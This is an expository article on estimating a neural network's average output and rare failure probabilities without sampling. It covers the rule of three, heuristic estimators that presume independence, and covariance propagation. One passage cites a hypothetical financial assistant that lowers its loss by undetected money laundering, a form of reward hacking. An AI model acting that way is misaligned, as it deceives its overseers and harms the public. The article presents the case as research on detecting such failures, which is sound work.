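# Estimating the Expected Output of Neural Networks Without Sampling, and What the Results Can Certify

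## Expected values, sampling, and what counts as a guarantee

The expected output of a neural network is its average output over a stated distribution of inputs, with the weights held fixed. Much of what people want to know about a network is an average of this kind, including its loss, accuracy and failure rate. The usual way to estimate such an average is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. The alternative is to compute the average from the weights and a mathematical description of the inputs, without running the network on any of them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compares the choice to evaluating a one-dimensional integral, where random points give an approximation but a closed form, where one exists, takes far less computation. Networks rarely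 have a usable closed form, so researchers rely on a range of approximations and bounds, and much more has been proved about some of these than others.

### The network and the quantity to average

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is about the simplest network that raises all the difficulties. It multiplies a list x of n numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by another matrix, and so on. One such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU and one hidden layer, the output is W₂·ReLU(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. Each entry of a hidden layer is called a neuron.

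The standard input distribution in this field is n independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, points out in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that a generative model can turn random noise into structured inputs such as photographs or text. A generator followed by a classifier is therefore also a function of noise. The main restriction is that someone must be able to write the distribution down, which so far rules out a dataset with no formula behind it. Wu and colleagues think board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments qualify.

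The quantity to average can be a loss or a failure indicator, which is 1 if the network fails on an input and 0 if it does not. The expectation of a failure indicator is the probability of failure, p. In the Alignment Research Center's version, a model M produces an output, a detector C labels that output catastrophic (1) or not (0), and the target is E[C(M(x))], the average label over inputs x. The detector may be wrong, which is a separate problem. It may also be much slower than M, too slow to check every output in deployment, which is one reason to estimate the average in advance.

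### What N runs can show

Suppose Y has mean μ and variance σ² over the input distribution, and we average its values on N independently drawn inputs. The average has expectation μ, so sampling has no systematic error. Variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N², so the variance of the average is Nσ²/N² = σ²/N. The typical error, or standard error, is the square root of this, σ/√N, so each additional correct decimal digit requires a hundred times as many samples.

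*Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, uses the method to estimate the probability that a standard Gaussian falls between 0.8 and 0.9, which is about 0.027795. A million draws gave 0.027535, which is 0.9% too low. The formula predicts a typical error of 0.6%.

The standard error σ/√N does not depend explicitly on the number of inputs n, while the effort of numerical integration typically grows exponentially with n. Sampling is therefore the default for networks with thousands of inputs and a strong baseline for any method meant to replace it.

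Sampling is inefficient for estimating the probability p of a rare failure. A failure indicator has variance p(1−p), which is at most 1/4, so 2,500 runs always bring the standard error down to 0.01 or less. But an error of 0.01 is useless for a failure that happens one time in a million, because the error must be small relative to p. With N runs, the relative error is √((1−p)/(pN)), so bringing it down to r takes N = (1−p)/(p·r²) runs, which grows without limit as p shrinks. At p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10%, N is about a hundred million.

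Sampling can even be less accurate than always guessing zero. That guess has an error of exactly p, while sampling has a typical error of about √(p/N), which is larger than p when p is below 1/N. Wu and colleagues note this crossover and its consequence for training: the sampled inputs a procedure learns from may never include a rare and dangerous event, in which case the trained model doesn't account for it.

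Sampling can still certify a bound on the failure probability when no failure turns up. If the failure probability is p, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1−p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N for large N (the 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996). Any failure probability above 3/N would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of samples of that size. So N clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Raising the confidence to 99% only changes the 3 to 4.6, so the same bound takes about 1.5 times as many runs, but a bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

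*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, worked through this problem for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the study. This rate is almost exactly 3/N, where N is the number of miles driven. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the field needed other methods of showing safety. The same arithmetic applies to sampling a network, although each run takes far fewer resources than a mile of driving.

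An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes 167 patients who received a new contrast agent, none of whom had a serious reaction. The rule of three bounds the risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, but the absence of reactions is not evidence that the new agent is twelve times riskier. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the corresponding 95% limit drops to 0.11%. This tighter limit is reasonable, but it comes mostly from the prior rather than from the 167 patients.

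In their other example, the newborn daughter of one of the authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the "cautious" upper bound on the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives just under a 2% chance that she has the disorder. With the authors' best estimate of the rate, it gives about 5%. The high estimate of the false-positive rate led to a low estimate of her chance of having the disorder, and underestimating that chance was the dangerous error.

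### Products and compositions

Computing an average from the weights requires carrying it through the network step by step. Means pass through a matrix multiplication exactly, because E[aX + bY] = aE[X] + bE[Y] whether or not X and Y are independent.

Products are the basic difficulty. The rule for them is

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]) and measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Take two neurons with the same Gaussian input z, one computing ReLU(z) and the other ReLU(−z). Each has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and the product of the means is about 0.16. But one of the two neurons is always zero, so their actual product is zero on every input. The covariance is −0.16 and accounts for the whole difference.

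Logical conditions have the same problem, because "A and B" is the product of two 0/1 values. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), where each x is an independent fair coin flip. Each condition in parentheses is true with probability 1/4, so multiplying them gives 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because the circuit only needs three coins to come up 1 and the multiplication counts x₂ twice. One shared input makes this estimate wrong by a factor of two, and in an MLP every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next.

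Means and covariances do not determine the expected product of three or more quantities. Let x and y be independent fair bits, and let z be 1 exactly when x and y differ. Any two of the three are independent, so their covariance is zero. But x, y and z are never all 1, so their expected product is 0, while multiplying their means gives 1/8.

Composition is the other difficulty, because E[f(X)] generally differs from f(E[X]) unless f is linear. For example, if z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then ReLU(E[z]) is 0 while E[ReLU(z)] is about 0.40. The mean of a neuron's output therefore depends on the spread of its input as well as the mean, and strictly on the input's whole distribution.

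The spread of a neuron's input depends on covariances. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(A − B), where A and B are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of A − B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The neuron's mean output is about 0.56 if A and B are independent, but zero if they are always equal. So ignoring a covariance at one layer gives a wrong mean at the next, and further layers can compound the error. One response, the presumption of independence, is to take E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] until there is a reason to do otherwise, and a research programme has developed around it.

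### Three conditions, each one in a million

The Alignment Research Center uses a small example to show how knowing a system's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the failure detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the whole system would take around 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring each condition separately takes roughly three million by the center's count. That count is optimistic, because a million runs per condition yield only about one hit each on average, which leaves a relative error near 100% on every factor. Reducing the error to 10% per factor takes a hundred million runs per condition, but the total is still less than a billionth of 10¹⁸.

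Without the independence assumption, the failure probability could be any value from 0 to 10⁻⁶. It is 0 if the three conditions never hold together, and 10⁻⁶ if they hold on exactly the same inputs. It cannot be higher, because all three conditions cannot hold together more often than any one of them does. The three separate probabilities therefore prove only an upper bound of 10⁻⁶. The 10⁻¹⁸ figure, which is a trillion times smaller, is an estimate that depends on assuming independence.

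Even a slight dependence between the conditions can make the estimate far too low. If some unusual kind of input, with probability 10⁻¹², triggers all three conditions at once, the failure probability is at least 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate. Such inputs account for only a millionth of the cases where any given condition holds, so no realistic measurement of the separate probabilities would reveal them. Ruling them out requires knowing how the network and the detector compute the three conditions.

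### Averaging over inputs and averaging over weights

Two different averages appear in the mathematics of neural networks. Averaging over inputs with the weights fixed describes a particular network, while averaging over random weights with the input fixed describes a population of networks. Physicists call the first a quenched average and the second an annealed average. Wu and colleagues study the average over inputs, but observe that most of the theory of very wide networks concerns the output distribution over random weights.

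Averaging a network's output over random weights can give a very different answer from averaging it over inputs with the weights fixed. If an MLP's last step is multiplication by a matrix of independent random weights with mean zero, its expected output over the weights is exactly zero for every input. For one fixed draw of the weights, the average over inputs is generally not zero, because the last hidden layer's ReLU neurons have positive means and the fixed weights generally don't cancel them out. Computing that average requires the actual weights.

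Both averages can appear in a single statement. To measure how accurate an estimator is across many networks, a researcher can square the difference between the estimate and the true average over inputs for each network, then average those squares over networks. Each estimate is still for a network with fixed weights, and the weights are random only in the average over networks.

### Kinds of guarantee

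Sampling offers statistical confidence. A 95% confidence level means that, for any fixed network, at most about 5% of possible input samples lead to a false bound. This holds however complicated the network is, and even if an adversary chose its weights, as long as the weights were chosen before the test inputs were drawn and those inputs are independent draws from the stated distribution. The argument fails if the test reuses the training inputs or if the network is deployed on inputs from another distribution.

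A proof about one network has no such 5%. It establishes that this network, with these weights, has an expected loss or failure probability no greater than some number. This is a worst-case guarantee, and if someone else can check the proof, it is also a certificate. A true bound can still be useless. For example, every network has a failure probability of at most 1. The 10⁻⁶ bound in the three-condition example is much better, but it depends on the three separate probabilities used to derive it. If someone measured those by sampling, the bound holds only with statistical confidence.

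An average-case guarantee bounds an estimator's average error over a distribution of networks. If μ(θ) is the true average for weights θ and G(θ) is the estimate, the guarantee is that E[(G(θ) − μ(θ))²] is at most some ε², where the expectation is over random θ. Wu and colleagues prove a result of this form, up to constant factors, for wide MLPs with random weights. If the mean squared error is ε², at most one network in a hundred can have an error of 10ε or more, but the guarantee can't tell us whether a particular network is among them. It also doesn't apply to networks from outside the distribution, and training moves the weights in a chosen direction rather than drawing them at random.

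Many estimates have no guarantee. The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ is one, unless somebody proves that the conditions are independent. Such an estimate may still be very accurate in practice, and researchers can gather evidence for this by comparing the method with sampling on events common enough to sample. The rarest failures can't be checked this way, so trusting an estimate of them means extrapolating from easier cases.

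## Treating unknown correlations as zero: heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often presume independence by setting an unknown covariance to zero, but they have no written rule for when they may. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could do this. They note that the mathematician Terence Tao had already stated the principle. They argue that someone who must estimate E[XY] without knowing anything about how X relates to Y has no more reason to guess a positive covariance than a negative one.

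### Counting twin primes

A twin prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but it is easy to estimate roughly how many there are up to N. By the prime number theorem, a random integer x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That number grows without limit as N increases. If we also presume that different pairs are independent of each other, the probability that there are infinitely many is 1.

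The two events are not independent, however. The numbers x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even, so they are both odd half the time, while independence predicts a quarter. Correcting for this doubles the estimate. Division by 3 works the other way. Independence predicts that neither number is a multiple of 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, but x and x + 2 can't both be multiples of 3, so the multiples rule out two of the three possible remainders of x and the true probability is 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any odd prime p the factor is

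(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²,

which is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. The factors approach 1 so quickly that their product over all odd primes settles at about 0.660. Together with the doubling, this makes the estimate 1.32N/(ln N)², about 30% above the first one.

The correction doesn't refute the original argument, because the prime number theorem still supplies the density and we still presume independence wherever nobody has noticed a relationship. According to the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, no further correction matters for large N. The conjecture seems to agree with the numerical data but is unproved.

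A correction can also overturn an estimate completely. The same steps predict about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 1, and give a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of x and x + 1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano, Neyman and Xu therefore separate two sources of error, chance and defeasibility. Defeasibility is the possibility that someone will notice a relationship that changes the answer. The probability of 1 for pairs that differ by 1 allowed for chance but not for defeasibility. Chance alone can explain some errors. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the first estimate predicts about one twin prime pair, and there are four (starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091), but a count that high would come up about 7% of the time at the corrected density.

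### How often the presumption works

Christiano, Neyman and Xu looked through Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated from a random sample that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they were judging their own arguments.

Settled problems are a better test of the heuristic. Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4, treating "x is a sum of two fourth powers" and "x is a fourth power" as independent gives a 2.8% chance that any solutions exist, and there are none. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ also has no solutions. The heuristic predicts infinitely many, though very sparse, solutions to this equation, and Noam Elkies disproved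 the conjecture in 1988.

For n = 3 the heuristic fails. It gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which has a probability of about 5% under the heuristic. The heuristic does not account for an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. The identity was known centuries before anyone proved Fermat's theorem in full, but it is far from obvious, and the original calculation contains no sign of it.

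### The estimator and its required properties

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator, which is still hypothetical, would instead take a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and output a number G(Y | Π), its best estimate of Y based on those arguments. It would take a set because a single argument, unlike a proof, isn't conclusive. It would not search for arguments itself, so its estimates would be only as good as the arguments it receives.

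Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the sum. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate of the sum to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

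Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask for six properties:

- For any constant c, G(c | Π) = c, because there is nothing to estimate. This covers only numbers already written out. G(2·2 | Π) need not be 4 until an argument does the multiplication.
- For any constants a and b, G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π). True expectations are linear, and without this rule the estimates of the parts can contradict the estimate of the whole.
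- For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument π* such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π*. Heuristic arguments should be able to express at least as much as proofs. Combined with linearity, this keeps an estimate within any bounds that someone has proved.
- Adding an argument that is irrelevant to X leaves G(X | Π) unchanged, since it contains no information about X.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing, for the same reason.
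- If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π). This is the presumption of independence.

The rules about irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think" precisely.

Linearity rules out some natural estimators, such as one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and outputs the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. This estimator gives 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). These estimates add up to 2, but exactly one of the products equals 1, so the true total is 1. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each product.

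In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their own best attempt, cumulant propagation, fails to respect proofs, because setting an unknown covariance to zero can contradict the covariances already known. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, with Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, and suppose nobody has computed Cov(X, Z). Setting it to zero gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

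although a square can't have a negative average. The two known covariances in fact force the third to be at least 0.62. Replacing −1.2 with zero would throw away information, and a simple version of that rule would break linearity. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the covariance X and Z would have if they were jointly Gaussian and related only through Y. The average is then 0.42. This repair is cheap for covariances, but for dependence among larger groups of variables the authors know of none that avoids an exponential increase in computing time.

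### Valid, spurious and selective arguments

The main open problem of the 2022 paper is to find an estimator G that accepts intuitively valid uses of the presumption without accepting spurious ones. G accepts an informal argument that some quantity X is about μ if the argument has a formal version π such that G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π, even if someone chose the other arguments in Π to mislead.

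Nobody has defined a spurious argument, so Christiano, Neyman and Xu use test cases where a large change to the estimate would astonish experts. One is SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Treating its intermediate values as independent gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that a random input produces all zeros. A valid argument that changed this estimate by as much as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis, so an argument that moves an estimator that far is probably spurious. An estimator with the right answers hard-coded could pass any fixed list of such cases, so the authors proposed keeping a private set of test problems.

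It is hard to allow legitimate corrections to a heuristic estimate without also allowing arbitrary ones. Harald Cramér's well-known model treats the primes as a random set that includes each integer x with probability 1/ln x. The model needs correcting, for example to account for all primes above 2 being odd. But if an argument may prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, it can reach any conclusion through a contrived choice of property.

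Selective arguments are a separate problem, because each one can be valid. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, with a sum of 60. Presenting proofs of only those nine moves the estimate from 90 to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. The other eleven digits add up to 18, and presenting only those moves it to 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. The true sum is 78, so both selections leave the estimate further off than it was with no arguments. For this reason, Christiano, Neyman and Xu do not require each new argument to improve the estimate. Even an unbiased search will sometimes make it worse by chance, and someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. In this example the remaining proofs correct the estimate, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu also describe cases where cherry-picking keeps an estimator from reaching a reasonable answer in any finite time.

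A person who saw nine high digits in a row might also conclude that the unseen digits tend to be high. Sampling depends on this kind of inference, which is why it needs random draws. The 2022 paper's definition of a heuristic estimator technically allows sampling, but the paper is mainly about "deductive" estimators, where learning one term of a sum changes only that term. The paper has no formal definition of the distinction. Banning randomness would not rule out sampling, because a fixed list of random-looking inputs is deterministic and is still a sample. The paper focuses on deductive estimates because a sample average can show that a circuit nearly always outputs 1 without showing what in the circuit makes it do so.

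Selection matters for how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where this work was done, wants to use these estimators. One use is to find a set of arguments Π that explains why a network's average loss is low, meaning that G(average loss | Π) is low, and then use the same Π to estimate the loss on a new input. If the estimate is high but the actual loss is low, the network did well on that input for some other reason. ARC's example is a financial assistant that scores well by laundering money in a way the loss function does not detect. Searching for a Π that makes the estimated loss low is selective by design. This selection is tolerable when sampling has already confirmed that the average loss is low, but there is no such check on the probability of a very rare failure.

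### Making errors unpredictable

The six properties still allow many different estimators, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for another property to narrow the choice. They started from the idea that a rational person can't predict which way new evidence will change their mind. If they could, they would already have changed it. By analogy, a heuristic estimator's errors should be unpredictable from the arguments it has already taken into account.

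Their simplest formal version is iterated estimation. For every expression Y, and whenever Π′ is a subset of Π,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G is the estimate after more arguments, and the outer G estimates that number from fewer arguments. In the square-root example, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5. At that point, the estimate of what G will output after the second proof should also be 90.5, although that output turns out to be 90. The name comes from the law of iterated expectations, which is the same rule for ordinary conditional averages.

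A more demanding condition, error orthogonality, brings in a second expression X. Whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both subsets of Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of X that uses no more information than the estimate of Y. If the product had a nonzero estimate, adding some multiple of G(X | Π₁) to the estimate of Y would improve it. The product's estimate can be nonzero when Π₁ is not a subset of Π. For example, let Π be empty, and let Π₁ contain the proof of the first digit, with X equal to that digit. A high digit then means both a high estimate of X and a sum above 90, so the error is predictable, but only from a proof that the estimate of Y did not use.

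A weakness of both conditions is that they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation just by having a special rule that recognises expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and outputs G(Y | Π′). We also learn little about simple cases from these conditions, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code, which nobody has written yet.

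The authors therefore tried replacing the outer G with a true average over a stated distribution of expressions. An estimator f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y))·X] = 0,

where X is now a predictor, a number computed from the expression Y. Setting X = 1 means that the errors average to zero. Setting X = f(Y) means that they are uncorrelated with the estimate itself, a condition called self-accuracy. In general, X-accuracy means that adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce the mean squared error. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator 3c₂ meets both conditions, but it is not c₁-accurate, and adding 2c₁ makes it perfect.

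Linear regression on a set of predictors always produces an estimator that is accurate with respect to all of them, but the regression coefficients can be hard to compute. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied this difficulty using the expected product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. This expectation is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs, and each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. There are 3 pairings for four variables and 654,729,075 for twenty. A natural heuristic estimate adds up only some of the terms, chosen so that the partial sum has a compact formula. Merging two partial sums by regression requires counting the pairings they share. The researchers prove that this is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. Approximate merging works when the partial sums do not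 overlap too heavily. The researchers leave the general case open and conjecture that no efficient method of any kind can merge such estimates with exact accuracy.

The paper's other test was the permanent of a matrix, which adds up every product that takes one entry from each row and each column. Treating the choices in different rows as independent gives one estimate, treating those in different columns as independent gives another, and using only the total of all the entries gives a third. Merging the three by regression gives an estimate that is accurate in the paper's sense, but it can be negative even when every entry is positive. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 4 in the top left corner and 0.01 everywhere else has permanent 0.0401, but the paper's formula gives −1.45. A natural alternative for matrices with positive entries is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by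 the third. This estimate is never negative, but it isn't accurate in the paper's sense.

The authors concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right way to formalise unpredictable errors. Accuracy would also have been a weak assurance, because it limits the average error and the error's correlations but not the size of individual errors. For example, in the Gaussian product test, where the true values average to zero, an estimator that always outputs zero is both 1-accurate and self-accurate.

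### Heuristic estimates compared with proofs

A heuristic argument can give an estimate when a proof is infeasible. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues consider the number of primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is a billion. About one in a billion integers of that size is prime, so they estimate 1,000 primes and would be confident that the true count lies between 500 and 2,000. Proving even that range may require an infeasible brute-force check. ARC similarly believes that tight bounds on the interesting behaviours of large networks are infeasible to prove, but that useful heuristic arguments about a network might be no longer than the network itself.

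A heuristic estimate ignores any relationship nobody has mentioned, so nothing limits its error, whereas a proof has to rule out every relationship that could change the answer. In an example from Christiano, Neyman and Xu, fifteen balls start at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table and move off in random directions. Treating the balls as independent reduces the problem from 60 changing numbers to 4, and gives an almost exactly 50% chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds. The same method would take no more computation for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate.

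That estimate is probably good, but its prediction of the small remaining bias towards the left is poor. Assuming independence, the predicted bias shrinks exponentially with time t. But if all the balls start far enough apart and moving almost parallel to the centre line, they won't have collided or left the left half by time t. The probability of this shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, so after a long time it accounts for most of the true bias. Assuming independence can give a similarly poor estimate of the probability of a rare failure, as in the earlier three-condition example.

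By late 2024, ARC still regarded linearity and respect for proofs as sound requirements, but some estimators satisfy both and still behave unreasonably. ARC had not found a satisfactory version of the unpredictability condition to add to these requirements. Its research had mostly moved to directly modelling the statistical properties of a network's internal values, and by 2025 it was judging estimators by whether they could match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute.

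## Propagating means and covariances through a network

Covariance propagation estimates a network's average output by carrying a mean and a covariance matrix through the network, one layer at a time. The mean μ has one entry per neuron, and the covariance matrix Σ has one entry for each pair of neurons, with the variances on its diagonal. Versions of the method go back to at least 1999, and most were meant to show how noise in a network's input affects its output.

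### One layer at a time

A layer starts with a linear step, y = Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix and b is a list of constants (the biases). If x has mean μ and covariance Σ, then y has

mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. These formulas are exact for any distribution of x.

For the ReLU step, where the average depends on the whole distribution of y, covariance propagation treats y as jointly Gaussian, with the mean and covariance it has just computed. For a neuron whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, this gives

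E[ReLU(y)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

Var(ReLU(y)) = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ) − E[ReLU(y)]²,

where φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t. There is also a formula for the covariance between two ReLU outputs, which is more complicated. The next layer then starts from these new means and covariances, and the method discards everything else about the distribution.

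If the network's input is Gaussian, the first hidden layer's y is exactly Gaussian, so the ReLU formulas introduce no error at that layer. Gabriel Wu's Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), gives the example of ReLU(x − 10) with x standard Gaussian. Sampling could not distinguish this function from one that is always zero, but the formula gives its exact mean, about 7.5 × 10⁻²⁵.

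From the second hidden layer on, the Gaussian assumption is an approximation. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, because each entry of y adds up contributions from many neurons, and such sums are often close to Gaussian. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) call this justification loose in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*.

For a layer of width n, computing WΣWᵀ takes on the order of n³ operations, while running one input through the layer takes about n². Propagating the covariance through the layer therefore takes roughly as much compute as running n samples.

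### A network with three neurons

Take the earlier pair of neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x) with x standard Gaussian, and let the output be ReLU(a + b − 1). Since a + b = |x|, the output is ReLU(|x| − 1). Its true average is 2φ(1) − 2Φ(−1), or about 0.167.

Suppose we propagate only the means. Both a and b have mean 0.399, so the last neuron's input has mean −0.202, and applying ReLU to that mean gives an estimated output of 0. This estimate is too low because the input varies around its mean and is positive whenever |x| is above 1, which happens 32% of the time.

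If we also use the variances of a and b, which are 0.341 each, and treat the two as independent, their sum has variance 0.682. With a mean of −0.202 and a standard deviation of 0.826, the ReLU formula gives 0.238, which is 43% too high. The error comes mainly from the independence assumption, which overstates the variance of the sum.

The covariance of a and b is −0.159, which reduces the variance of the sum to 0.363. The formula now gives 0.153, which is 8% too low. The means and covariances of a and b are exact, so all of this error comes from treating a + b − 1 as Gaussian. In fact, a + b − 1 can't fall below −1, where the Gaussian puts 9% of its probability, and its distribution has a longer tail on the high side. The Gaussian overestimates how often the last neuron is active (37% of the time instead of 32%) but underestimates its average output when active (0.41 instead of 0.53), and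 the second error is larger.

Ignoring covariances can cause much larger errors in a wide layer. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give an example in which m neurons each copy a standard Gaussian x and the output averages them. The output equals x, so its variance is 1, but treating the neurons as independent gives a variance of 1/m.

### Deduction–projection estimators

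All three estimates follow the same pattern, which Gabriel Wu calls a deduction–projection estimator. It alternates between deduction steps, which compute something exactly, and projection steps, which replace a complicated intermediate result with a simpler approximation. Without the projection steps, the final answer would be exact, but the intermediate results would usually become too complicated to compute.

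To build one for a network, a researcher chooses a family of simple distributions, a measure of how close two distributions are, and a way to find the closest member of the family. In covariance propagation, the family is all multivariate Gaussians and the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The closest Gaussian by this measure has the same mean and covariance as the original distribution, so the projection needs only those two statistics. The two cruder estimates in the example use smaller families, one of single points and the other of Gaussians with independent entries.

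The heuristic estimator that Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed takes a set of arguments, but a deduction–projection estimator does not. Gabriel Wu suggests that the choice of family of distributions plays that role, because it determines which relationships the estimate accounts for. His definition is informal and does not guarantee any particular accuracy. Using a richer family, such as mixtures of several Gaussians, or tracking higher-order cumulants could reduce the error.

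An estimator that sets unknown covariances to zero can imply that a square has a negative average. Covariance propagation with exact formulas for the ReLU step avoids this problem, because the matrix after each step is the covariance of a real distribution, a Gaussian passed through that step.

### Hermite expansions and the covariance of two neurons

The exact covariance of two ReLU outputs involves the probability that two correlated Gaussians both fall below given thresholds, which has no elementary formula. Gabriel Wu compares two methods of handling this. He prefers the first, which computes the probability by numerical integration. The second applies ReLU to one neuron at a time and projects back to a Gaussian after each, which needs only the simpler functions φ and Φ but adds many more approximations. In the three-neuron network, the second method would change the covariance of a and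 b from −0.159 to −0.25 and the final estimate from 0.153 to 0.088.

A third method is to expand the covariance as a series, using Hermite polynomials. The first few are

He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

They are orthogonal under a standard Gaussian z, which means that the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The square of He_k averages to k!. A function g with a finite average square can be written as

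g(z) = Σ c_k He_k(z)/k!, with c_k = E[g(z)·He_k(z)],

where the sum starts at k = 0. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) uses this expansion to analyse networks with Gaussian inputs. For ReLU it begins 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1). Stopping at degree d gives the polynomial of degree at most d with the smallest mean squared error under the Gaussian.

The expansion is useful for covariances because of how Hermite polynomials behave on correlated inputs. If z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, then He_j(z₁)·He_k(z₂) averages to zero when j and k differ, and to k!·ρᵏ when they are equal. Multiplying the expansions of g(z₁) and g(z₂) and taking the average therefore leaves only the matching terms:

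E[g(z₁)g(z₂)] = Σ c_k²ρᵏ/k!.

The k = 0 term is the product of the two means, so the remaining terms add up to the covariance.

Wright and colleagues derived a general version by a different route, using Fourier transforms. If y₁ and y₂ are jointly Gaussian with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ, then

Cov(g(y₁), g(y₂)) = Σ (ρᵏ/k!) · (σ₁ᵏ ∂ᵏm₁/∂μ₁ᵏ) · (σ₂ᵏ ∂ᵏm₂/∂μ₂ᵏ),

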